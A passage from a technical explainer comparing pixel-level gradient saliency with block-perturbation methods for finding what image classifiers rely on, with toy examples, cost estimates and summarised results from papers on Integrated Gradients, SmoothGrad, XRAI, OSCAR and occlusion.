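# Perturbing image blocks versus pixel-level saliency: two ways to find what an image classifier relies on

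## Pixels, blocks and importance scores

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that scores a picture for every class on a fixed list ("goldfish", "school bus", "tabby cat"). The scores alone do not show which parts of the picture produced them, and this can matter a lot. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that detects cows by the grass around them. Such a network could do well on ordinary test pictures but fail on a cow in a barn.

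Researchers have two main ways to find out what an image classifier relies on. Pixel-level saliency computes a score for every pixel, usually from the gradient of the network's output. Block perturbation divides the image into blocks, alters each one and records how much the output changes. The two methods often give different results for the same image, even when neither contains an error.

### What goes in and what comes out

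The network receives a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Many standard networks take a 224 by 224 grid, which has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 numbers. Networks trained on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most experiments in this field, return 1,000 numbers, one per class.

These raw outputs are the logits. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that they sum to one. The probability of a class therefore depends on the logits of all the other classes as well as its own. If there are two classes with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. If the second logit drops to 0, that probability rises to 0.88, although the evidence for the first class has not changed. For this reason, *Deep Inside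 Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit to search for pictures that a network would score highly for a class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, follows the same convention. The output for the class under study, usually the logit, is called the target score and written f(x), where x is the picture.

An attribution map assigns an importance score to every pixel or block of a single image. It usually appears as a heat map, often with red for parts that raise the target score and blue for parts that lower it. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method of making such a map depends on assumptions, for instance about what it means for part of the input to be absent.

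### Two probes on a small picture

If one input number is raised very slightly while the others stay fixed, the change in the target score divided by the size of the increase gives a slope. The slopes for all the input numbers together are the gradient. Back-propagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, works backwards from the output layer by layer and computes every slope in a single pass, so the inputs don't have to be changed one by one. Simonyan and colleagues turned these slopes into a map by dropping their signs and keeping the largest of each pixel's three colour-channel slopes.

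The block probe needs only the network's outputs. In the notation of Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, the removal score of a region Q is

Δ(Q) = f(x) − f(x without Q),

where "without Q" means that some stand-in content, the baseline, has replaced the pixels of Q. A positive score means that the target score fell when the region went. A negative one means that the region had been holding the score down.

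A toy example illustrates both methods. The picture has sixteen grey pixels in a four-by-four grid, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and is divided into four two-by-two blocks. The toy classifier's target score, f(x), is the sum of the brightnesses in the top-left block plus three times the sum in the bottom-right block. The other two blocks don't affect it. With the brightnesses below, f(x) = 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8. The baseline is black.

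| Block | Brightness of each pixel | Slope at each pixel | Removal score of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |

Both probes correctly pass over the two blocks that the classifier ignores. On the other two they give opposite rankings: the gradient is three times as large at the bottom right, while the removal score is three times as large at the top left. (The baseline matters as well. With a mid-grey of 0.5 in place of black, the removal scores would be 1.6 for the top left and −4.8 for the bottom right.)

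The toy classifier only adds, so removing each of a block's four pixels on its own gives scores that sum exactly to the score for removing the whole block. In a real network, the sum may differ from the block's score.

### What would a tiny change do, and what did this part contribute?

The opposite rankings come from two different questions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate them with an example about money. Someone puts x1 dollars into one investment and x2 into another, and the capital after ten years will be

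C = 1.05 x1 + 10 x2.

The next dollar should go into the second investment, whose slope is 10, compared with 1.05 for the first. This makes it nearly ten times better, however much the investor has already put into each. But if x1 was $100,000 and x2 only $1,000, the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. (The paper gives the last figure as $1,000, but its total requires $10,000.) The better investment contributed less because there was so little money in it. Similarly, the dim pixels at the bottom right of the toy picture have a large slope but contribute little because their values are small.

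Ancona and colleagues call the slope a local attribution and the contribution a global one. "Global" here still refers to a single input; it means that the comparison runs all the way to a baseline. They also show how the two are related. If the baseline is zero, the removal score of one input number equals

x_i × (the average slope as x_i runs from 0 to its actual value, with everything else fixed).

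In a linear model, the slope of the class score stays the same as an input goes from zero to its value in the picture, so the removal score equals the input times its gradient. In a deep network the slope can change along the way, and the gradient is only the slope at the picture itself. If the class score has levelled off by that point, the gradient is near zero even if the score rose steeply earlier.

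Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with images. They say a gradient map for a car detector shows what would make the image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car in the first place. Their algebra supports this, because they score each input by its squared slope, and these scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to f(x). The squared length measures how fast f can change near x.

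*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives a more vivid example, a photograph of a partly hidden rooster. A gradient map can highlight the pixels covering the bird, because changing them to look like the rooster would probably raise the classifier's "rooster" score. Those pixels contain none of the evidence the network used for "rooster".

This is no reason to discard the gradient. Anyone who wants to know how an attacker could flip a classification with a barely visible change needs exactly the local question. The trouble starts when someone reads the one kind of map as if it were the other, and the step is an easy one to take. Simonyan and colleagues described their map as showing the pixels that need to change least in order to affect the score most, and added that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. That expectation is often reasonable. It is still an empirical claim,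 and nothing in the definition of a gradient secures it. (Gradient maps of large networks also tend to be noisy, which is a separate difficulty.)

### What a block method has to settle

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, explain that the information in an image generally lies in the relationships among many pixels, so altering one pixel is unlikely to have much effect. Its neighbours carry almost the same content. Altering blocks gives a coarser map than altering single pixels, but a block is large enough that altering it can remove something recognisable.

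Anyone who builds a block method then faces four choices.

- **Partition.** How to divide the picture. The simplest answer is a grid of squares. The main alternative is superpixels, irregular blocks that follow the colours and edges of the image.
- **Alteration.** What to put in place of a block. A single flat colour is the most common filler, but some researchers use a blur, and others have a generative model paint in something plausible.
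- **Scoring rule.** How to get from outputs to one number per block. The removal score alters one block at a time. Other rules alter many blocks at once, in random combinations, and then average the outputs or fit a linear model to them.
- **Mapping back.** How to turn the block scores into a map at full resolution. One can give every pixel the score of its block, which leaves visible squares, or blend the scores of neighbouring blocks across their borders.

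The list follows the pipeline that Pihlgren and Främling separate into steps in their experiments. An earlier and more general scheme, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), covers models of any kind of data and has three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects. It does not list partition and mapping back as separate choices. That suits a table of patient records, where the columns are ready-made units. An image has no ready-made units larger than a pixel, so an explanation method has to define them and then map their scores back to the image.

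### What each probe costs

The unit of cost is the forward pass, one evaluation of the network on one image. Removing blocks one at a time takes one pass for the untouched picture and one more for every block. For a picture of side L and square blocks of side w, Danese and colleagues give the total as 1 + (L/w)². At 224 by 224 pixels this comes to:

| Side of a block | Number of blocks | Forward passes |
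|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 50,176 | 50,177 |
| 14 pixels | 256 | 257 |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 50 |

At a hundred passes per second, the bottom row takes half a second and the top row more than eight minutes, for one class of one picture. Computing a gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and gives a value for every pixel.

Because the formula contains a square, halving the side of the blocks quadruples their number, and so does doubling the side of the image while keeping the block size fixed. Danese and colleagues work with images that can exceed 8,192 pixels a side. An image of 8,192 pixels a side contains 65,536 blocks even when each block is 32 pixels a side.

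Methods that alter blocks in combination draw a random sample of the possible combinations, because 49 blocks allow 2⁴⁹ of them, over 500 trillion. The size of the sample determines how much computation these methods need. Pihlgren and Främling used up to 4,000 or 8,000 altered copies per picture, depending on the network, to match the original tests of RISE, the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues. Danese and colleagues use 1,024 passes for a picture of the standard size.

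Although the gradient takes little computation, it requires access to the inside of the network. Someone who can only send pictures to a classifier and read off the scores cannot run back-propagation through it, but can still compute removal scores.

### How researchers score a map

For a real network, nobody has the equivalent of the toy classifier's formula, so researchers have no known correct answer to check a map against. They use substitutes, all of which are open to dispute.

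Petsiuk and colleagues' version of the deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map scores as most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Their insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, and a larger area under its curve is better.

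Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) introduced Symmetric Relevance Gain in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* because tests that used only one removal order ranked methods differently depending on what replaced the removed pixels. They remove pixels or superpixels once from least to most important and once in the reverse order, then measure the area between the two resulting curves. A random importance map scores zero on average, and a larger area indicates a better map.

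Suppose we remove the toy picture's blocks one by one, filling each with black, and average the target score over the five stages from intact to empty. When we order the blocks by removal score, the average is 1.2 with the most important block first and 3.6 with the least important first, a gain of 2.4. When we order them by gradient, the averages are 1.68 and 3.12, a gain of 1.44. The removal map's larger gain is expected, because the test itself consists of removing blocks.

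The pointing game does not alter the image. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) take the highest point of the map and count a hit if it lies on an object of the right class, as marked by human annotators. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. They added a 15-pixel margin around each marked object to be fair to methods with very coarse maps. Danese and colleagues drop this margin because it can reward a coarse map whose peak only falls near the object.

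## Gradient saliency and pooling it over regions

The slopes in a gradient can be positive or negative, so drawing them as a map requires deciding whether to keep the signs. Simonyan and colleagues dropped them. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the better choice depends on the pictures. The signs are useful for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the strokes are always white and a positive slope therefore indicates evidence for the class. For ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps, perhaps because the same object, such as a ball, can produce positive slopes when it is brighter than its background and negative slopes when it is darker. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have slopes so far above the rest that the map can otherwise come out almost entirely black.

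A slope is a rate, in units of target score per unit of brightness. Multiplying it by the pixel's actual brightness gives an amount:

gradient times input at i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i,

where ∂f/∂x_i is the slope for input number i. This equals the number's removal score against a baseline of zero if the slope stays the same all the way down. In the toy picture it does: each top-left pixel gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and each bottom-right pixel 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

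Multiplying the gradient by the input tends to make maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn of two side effects. A black pixel always scores zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. Sharp edges in the photograph can also appear in the map, whether or not the gradient has edges there.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

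In a deep network the slope usually changes on the way down. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a network that has one input and one ReLU. (A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero.) The network computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. When x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must account for the whole change because it is the only input. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. This is called saturation, and it can happen when a photograph contains more than enough evidence for its class.

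Integrated Gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects the slope along the whole route from the baseline x′ to the picture x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from the baseline, usually black, with all pixels brightening together. The integral is the average slope for pixel i during the fade, and the factor in front of it is the pixel's total change in value. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the total change of 2 gives the correct score of 1. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 steps are needed. Sarpong and Commey note that with a black baseline and a single step, taken at the picture itself,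 the method reduces to gradient times input.

The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

The pixel attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the target score of the image and that of the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it does not hold for the plain gradient or for gradient times input. It makes Integrated Gradients a natural candidate for pooling, because the sum over a region is a share of a known total.

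Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how they are divided among the inputs. Suppose f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Throughout the fade, x₂ is three times x₁, so x₁ is always the smaller and the method gives it the full score of 1. x₂ gets nothing, although setting either input to zero would reduce the output to 0. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who supply the example, concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

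### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs are speckled with bright dots, many of which look random, on both the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the red, green and blue gradient values at one pixel of a picture while gradually adding a faint pattern of random noise to the whole picture. The final picture looked the same as the original, and the network classified every version correctly. Yet the pixel's gradient values fluctuated widely, even relative to the largest gradient value anywhere in the picture.

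If the slope at one exact point is so erratic, an average over the neighbourhood should mean more. SmoothGrad computes one:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k), k = 1, …, n,

where ∇f is the gradient and each ε_k is a fresh sheet of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The score of a pixel is therefore its average slope over many slightly noisy copies of the picture. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10–20% of the brightness range and saw little further improvement beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 pictures they found the maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and of Integrated Gradients. They judged this by eye.

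Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as an estimate of the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noisy inputs. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes a blurred version of the network, and the noise level σ determines the amount of blur. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for instance brighter than pure white, where the network has never seen data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures the probability that a sampled value falls out of range and reports figures as high as 12.62%.

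### Is the speckle real?

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the scattered pixels are central to how the network decides or the raw gradient is a poor measure of importance. Later work has found evidence for both, mostly by studying spatial frequency. Broad patches in a map count as low-frequency content, and sharp changes from one pixel to the next count as high-frequency.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, argue that the speckle is an artefact. Averaged over 1,000 images, gradient-based maps contained more high-frequency power than maps from methods that alter the image and measure how the output changes. They followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, and found that the high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling operation. Max-pooling shrinks an internal map by keeping only the largest value in each small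 window. On the way back, the window's whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value, which leaves a chequered pattern. Average-pooling spreads the gradient evenly, and substituting it weakened the pattern. An untrained ResNet50 behaved much like the trained one, which strongly supports their reading because a network with random weights has not learned to rely on anything.

They also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that the rest predicted how the output would respond to a change in the picture nearly as well as the full gradient did. Their method, FORGrad, applies such a filter before computing the map. The table gives their results for ResNet50. Faithfulness here is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. Occlusion replaces one patch at a time.

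| Method | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after filtering | Seconds per 100 pictures, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | – | 368 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

The gains are large, but Muzellec and colleagues chose each filter's cut-off to maximise this same faithfulness score, though on different pictures from the ones in the test. A second measure, the correlation between the scores of random sets of pixels and the effect of removing them, barely changed, which they attribute to that measure's bias towards high frequencies. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) adds that the cut-off is fixed for each network and method rather than for each picture, and that the filter can only suppress fine detail,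 not emphasise it. The filter could therefore worsen the saliency map for a picture whose evidence lies in a fine texture.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, that noisy gradients reflect a network's real reliance on high-frequency information. To test this, they trained otherwise identical networks with either a standard ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, or a version with a rounded corner, and measured the average spatial frequency of the plain gradient. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 0.390 with sharp corners to 0.202 with rounded ones, in the paper's scaled units. Because the explanation method was the same for both, the speckle must have come from the function that the network computes. SmoothGrad lowered the sharp network's figure to 0.286, and they count the difference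 of 0.104 as an "explanation gap", a departure from the original model. For the rounded network, the gap was only 0.005.

That gap is zero for the plain gradient by definition, so it cannot show whether the plain gradient is a good guide to what matters for a classification. The experiment also lends some support to the other side. Training stopped at a common cap on accuracy, and if networks of similar accuracy can differ so much in roughness, the task itself hardly requires the roughness. (Training against adversarial perturbations makes gradients smoother too.)

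Part of the disagreement goes away once one looks at what differentiation does to small ripples. Suppose that the target score depends on one pixel as

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

This function never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line f = x, and no one would see the difference on a graph. Its slope, however, is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. The ripple is tiny in the output but dominates the gradient. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove the general version: taking a gradient amplifies each component of a function in proportion to its frequency, and averaging over noise suppresses the high frequencies again. The two effects together let through a band of frequencies, and σ determines which band. They show that a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can contradict itself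 when σ changes. (The frequencies here run along a pixel's brightness, not across the picture. The paper with Gamba connects the two kinds.)

The speckle accurately shows how a tiny change would affect the score, but most of it is noise as a guide to which parts of the picture produced the score. This fits the max-pooling result: the losing pixels in a window have no influence under an infinitesimal change, but a slightly larger change can make one of them the winner.

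Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, measured how far individual pixel scores can be trusted. For each of 100 ImageNet pictures, they computed maps on 100 noisy copies and marked a fixed percentage of pixels in each map, those with the highest scores, as important. They certified a pixel if the probability of it being marked, or of it being left unmarked, was above 75%. The certificate guarantees that the more likely result stays the same for every change to the picture up to a set size. Among maps computed at the input layer, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the target score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs at each step. A missing certificate shows that a pixel's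 rank is unstable under the noise used in the test, which is much stronger than the changes covered by the guarantee.

Neither pixel-level nor block-level methods were consistently better in these results. LRP scores single pixels and did well, while Occlusion removes patches and did badly at the input layer. Coarseness did help overall, since all the methods were more robust when Anani and colleagues computed them at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged the result. But a stable map can still be useless, as the plain gradient at that layer produced an almost constant grid pattern that received many certificates but located objects no better than chance.

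### What pixel maps do well

The main advantage of gradient saliency is speed, as the table above shows. A plain gradient map took less than a hundredth of a second per image, while RISE took more than six seconds. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are much slower than a plain gradient because they need dozens of gradients for each map, but they were still about eight times as fast as Occlusion.

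Resolution matters when the evidence is small. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used LRP on a Fisher vector classifier, an older design than a deep network, that recognised horses with excellent accuracy. For some horse pictures, the map highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had this kind of tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out weakened the classifier's "horse" output considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A map made of large blocks would have highlighted the corner without singling out the lettering.

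Fine-grained maps still depend on the viewer knowing what to look for. The same researchers inspected a deep network's maps for all 20 classes and missed that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding along the image borders. They found this only when they used a computer to group the maps.

Pixel maps can also use positive and negative values to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. However, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that the sign of the averaged slope in Integrated Gradients can depend on how far the averaging extends towards the baseline, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel counted against the class.

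### Four ways of pooling

If single-pixel scores are unreliable, combining them over regions lets errors in different directions partly cancel. If the errors were independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over a block of 14 by 14 pixels would cut their spread to a fourteenth. Pooling acts as a crude low-pass filter. In Muzellec and colleagues' pictures for gradient times input, the best cut-off was about ten cycles per image, which removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 22 pixels. The best-scoring gradient map was therefore already about as coarse as a map of small blocks.

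The result depends on the rule for combining the pixel scores. The example below uses four regions of an imaginary saliency map, three with four pixels each and one with twenty. The figures in brackets are each region's rank under the given rule.

| Region | Pixel scores | Sum | Mean | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 8 (2) | 2 (1) | 8 (3) |
| Fence | 6, −5, 5, −6 | 0 (3) | 0 (3) | 22 (1) |
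| Sky | twenty pixels of 0.5 | 10 (1) | 0.5 (2) | 10 (2) |
| Collar | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −2 (4) | −0.5 (4) | 2 (4) |

The sum and the mean rank different regions first. The sky has the largest sum only because it is large, since each of its pixels scores lower than any pixel of the eye. Taking the mean removes that advantage by dividing by area. Both rules give the same order on a grid of equal squares, but the order can change with superpixels and anatomical regions, which can differ greatly in size.

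The fence's sum of 0 comes from sign cancellation, and whether it is right depends on the question. If the scores are plain slopes, the 0 means that brightening all four pixels by the same tiny amount would have no effect. The sum of absolute values gives the largest effect possible when each pixel can either brighten or darken by that amount, and for the fence this is very large. If the scores come from Integrated Gradients, the plain sum has a further advantage because, by completeness, the sums over all regions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Taking absolute values destroys this property. Even so, a region's sum matches its removal score only under special conditions.

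Another drawback of absolute values is that noise can no longer cancel, so a region of pure speckle gets a high total. This may partly explain why Muzellec and colleagues got larger improvements from filtering the gradient than from filtering the finished map, since a plain gradient map has usually lost its signs by then.

The fourth rule replaces the pooled values with their ranks, which helps when combining maps from many pictures into one summary. Suppose the eye has a mean score of 2 in each of three pictures, while the sky scores 0.5, 0.5 and 20. The sky then has the higher average, 7 to 2. Ranking the two regions within each picture and then taking the median rank puts the eye first, and the one extreme picture has no effect. However, ranks discard the size of a lead, so a region that scores slightly higher than the next gets the same rank as one that scores far higher.

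### XRAI

XRAI is an early method built on pooled gradients. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) developed it at Google from Integrated Gradients.

1. Over-segment the picture, that is, cut it into many more pieces than it has objects. The algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and runs at six settings, from fine to coarse, so the pieces overlap. XRAI ignores pieces smaller than 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels so that they include their own edges.
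2. Compute Integrated Gradients from a black baseline and again from a white one, and combine the two. With black alone, dark pixels get almost no credit, and the map of a black beetle highlights the bright background. With both, every pixel has the same total distance to travel.
3. Start with an empty mask. For each piece, add up the scores of the pixels that the mask does not yet cover and divide by their number.
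4. Add the piece with the highest result to the mask, and repeat until the mask fills the picture or the pieces run out. The order in which pieces join is their ranking.

Despite the talk of sums, the rule in step 3 is a mean. (The published results use a variant that averages over the piece and the existing mask together.)

The argument for regions rests on a sanity check with two-pixel images. Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed functions that equal 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and take random values below 0.5 at all other points of a coarse grid. Both pixels are essential at the peak, because changing either one destroys the classification, so a sound method should give both a score above zero. The plain gradient and gradient times input fail because the slope at the peak is zero. For some of the functions, Integrated Gradients also failed, giving one of the pixels no credit.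 Its path from black to the peak passes through the random values, which determine how the score is divided between the two pixels, but the sum of their scores remained reliable.

Completeness guarantees that last result, however, because the two pixels are the whole picture and their scores must add up to the difference between the peak and the baseline. The test shows convincingly that single scores can be arbitrary, but not that the sum over part of a picture is any less so. As evidence for that, Kapishnikov and colleagues offer a photograph of a cat and a dog with scores for the class "cat". Both animals had pixels with positive and negative scores, but the scores inside the cat's box summed to a positive number and those inside the dog's box to a negative one. This makes sense because they were explaining the softmax probability, and evidence for "dog" lowers the probability of "cat".

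Kapishnikov and colleagues also compared methods with a test similar to the insertion test. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 0.760, XRAI 0.749 and Integrated Gradients with both baselines 0.575. Gradient times input scored 0.315, below the 0.445 of a random order. On another network, Inception, XRAI scored 0.720 and Grad-CAM 0.703. Grad-CAM follows the gradient back only to the last convolutional layer, uses it to weight that layer's small internal maps, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. Pooling clearly improved on the pixel scores it started from, but Grad-CAM, which is coarse and uses no segmentation, did about as well. The test may have favoured both XRAI and Grad-CAM because it measures restored content by compressed file size. Kapishnikov and colleagues preferred this to area, which penalises connected regions.

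### OSCAR: from single pictures to a dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses pooled saliency maps to detect shortcuts across a whole dataset. A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not part of the task. The paper's method, OSCAR, compares three models: the model being tested, a baseline trained on the same task with data balanced as far as possible for a sensitive attribute such as sex, and a model trained to predict that attribute. A shortcut is likely if the tested model's maps highlight the same regions as the attribute model's maps and the baseline's maps do not.

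For every test picture and each model, OSCAR computes an attribution map, takes the mean score in each block, and ranks the blocks from most to least important. The median of a block's ranks over all pictures goes into a profile, one per model. The pictures must therefore be roughly aligned, so that a given block shows the same part of a face or chest each time. The last step is a partial correlation:

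ρ = corr(e_test, e_attribute),

where e_test is what remains of the test model's profile after a linear regression on the baseline model's profile, and e_attribute is the same for the attribute model. A high ρ means that the two models agree about the blocks in ways that the baseline model cannot explain. Since ρ is an average of products, one per block, each block's product shows how much it adds to the agreement, and these products form a map of the suspected shortcut.

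Achara and colleagues built the shortcuts into the training data. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the models had to tell blond hair from other colours, and all but 50 of the test model's 10,000 training pictures showed either a blond woman or a non-blond man. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, they had to find fluid around the lungs. Sex was again the attribute, and the imbalance was the same. The partial correlations were high throughout.

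| Dataset and network | 8 by 8 | 16 by 16 |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Achara and colleagues describe 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 as block sizes, but these may be the number of blocks along each side, which would match the 64 and 256 superpixels in a parallel test. Superpixels gave almost the same values, from 0.79 to 0.97, and an anatomical atlas of 95 brain regions gave 0.89 for a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. As they added more counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. The correlation stayed highly stable when they retrained each model from 100 different random starting points.

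They then used the shortcut map to correct the test model without retraining. The correction weakens the shortcut regions in the network's last internal maps and strengthens the regions tied to the task. They tuned the two settings that control its strength on three quarters of the test pictures and measured the effect on the remaining quarter, holding out each quarter in turn. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for the worst-performing of the four combinations of label and sex. As a control, they shuffled the positions of the map's values.

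| Dataset and network | Before | With the map | With a shuffled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 20.79 | 74.8 | 21.14 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.19 | 37.99 | 27.07 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 25.87 | 30.25 | 21.2 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.62 | 33.36 | 26.1 |

The first row is impressive, and the control shows that the location of the blocks matters there. On the X-rays the correction helped little, and with InceptionV3 it made the results slightly worse. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because the fluid does not always appear in the same place, so a single map for the whole dataset cannot pick out the right regions in each image.

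OSCAR concludes that blocks work better than pixels, because averaging smooths out pixel noise and ranking removes differences of scale. Its evidence is the stability of the block profiles, not a comparison with single-pixel profiles. OSCAR's default maps come from Grad-CAM. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 is a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The blocks in the grid tests are smaller than that, at most 28 pixels wide. They therefore had hardly any pixel noise to smooth, and they had no opposite signs to cancel because OSCAR sets negative values to zero before pooling. Tests with LRP, which does start from pixels, gave similarly stable correlations for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, but they too kept only the positive values. OSCAR provides good evidence that ranked blocks can expose a shortcut across a dataset, but little evidence about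 whether pooling can make a noisy pixel gradient usable.

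## Measuring a block's importance by altering it

Pooling adds up slopes, each of which describes how the target score responds to a tiny change in a single pixel. Removing a whole block and running the network again shows how the score changes without that block. Methods that do this differ in which blocks they leave visible in each altered copy and in how they turn the outputs into importance scores. Below, v(S) is the target score when only the blocks in the set S are visible and the baseline fills the rest.

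### Removing one block, or keeping only one

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a network locates the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. For a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". They also showed that a strong response inside the network does not guarantee that the output depends on it. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

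In symbols, the altered picture is

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + b ⊙ m,

where m is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it, b is the filler and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score is the removal score, f(x) − f(x′). The squares may overlap. In the version that Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested, a 29-pixel square moves three pixels at a time, which gives 66 by 66 positions and 4,356 forward passes.

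Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PAMI*, turn the design around. They keep one part of the picture, blur everything else, and take the output for the original class as the score of that part:

score of part j = v({j}).

If the parts overlap, a pixel gets the average score of all the parts that contain it. Shi and colleagues argue that covering part of an object often makes little difference, because the network can still use the other parts. Occlusion then finds only the most distinctive part and misses others that also contribute.

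Keeping only one part has the opposite weakness. If a network needs both a wheel and a cab to classify an image as a truck, neither scores anything alone, although removing either one would prevent that classification. The altered copies are also extreme, since by default PAMI keeps only a circle with a radius of 40 pixels, about a tenth of the area of a 224 by 224 picture.

The two designs can give very different impressions of how much of a picture the network needs. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, searched for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score. In one example, a region covering about 15% of the picture scored higher on its own than the whole picture. Blurring a region of about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring all of it.

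### Two goldfish in four blocks

Suppose a photograph has four blocks. A and B each contain a goldfish, C contains pond weed and D is plain water. The target score for "goldfish" is 8 if at least one fish is visible, plus 2 if the weed is visible. D never matters, so eight cases cover everything:

| Visible among A, B and C | Target score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 8 |
| B | 8 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 8 |
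| A and C | 10 |
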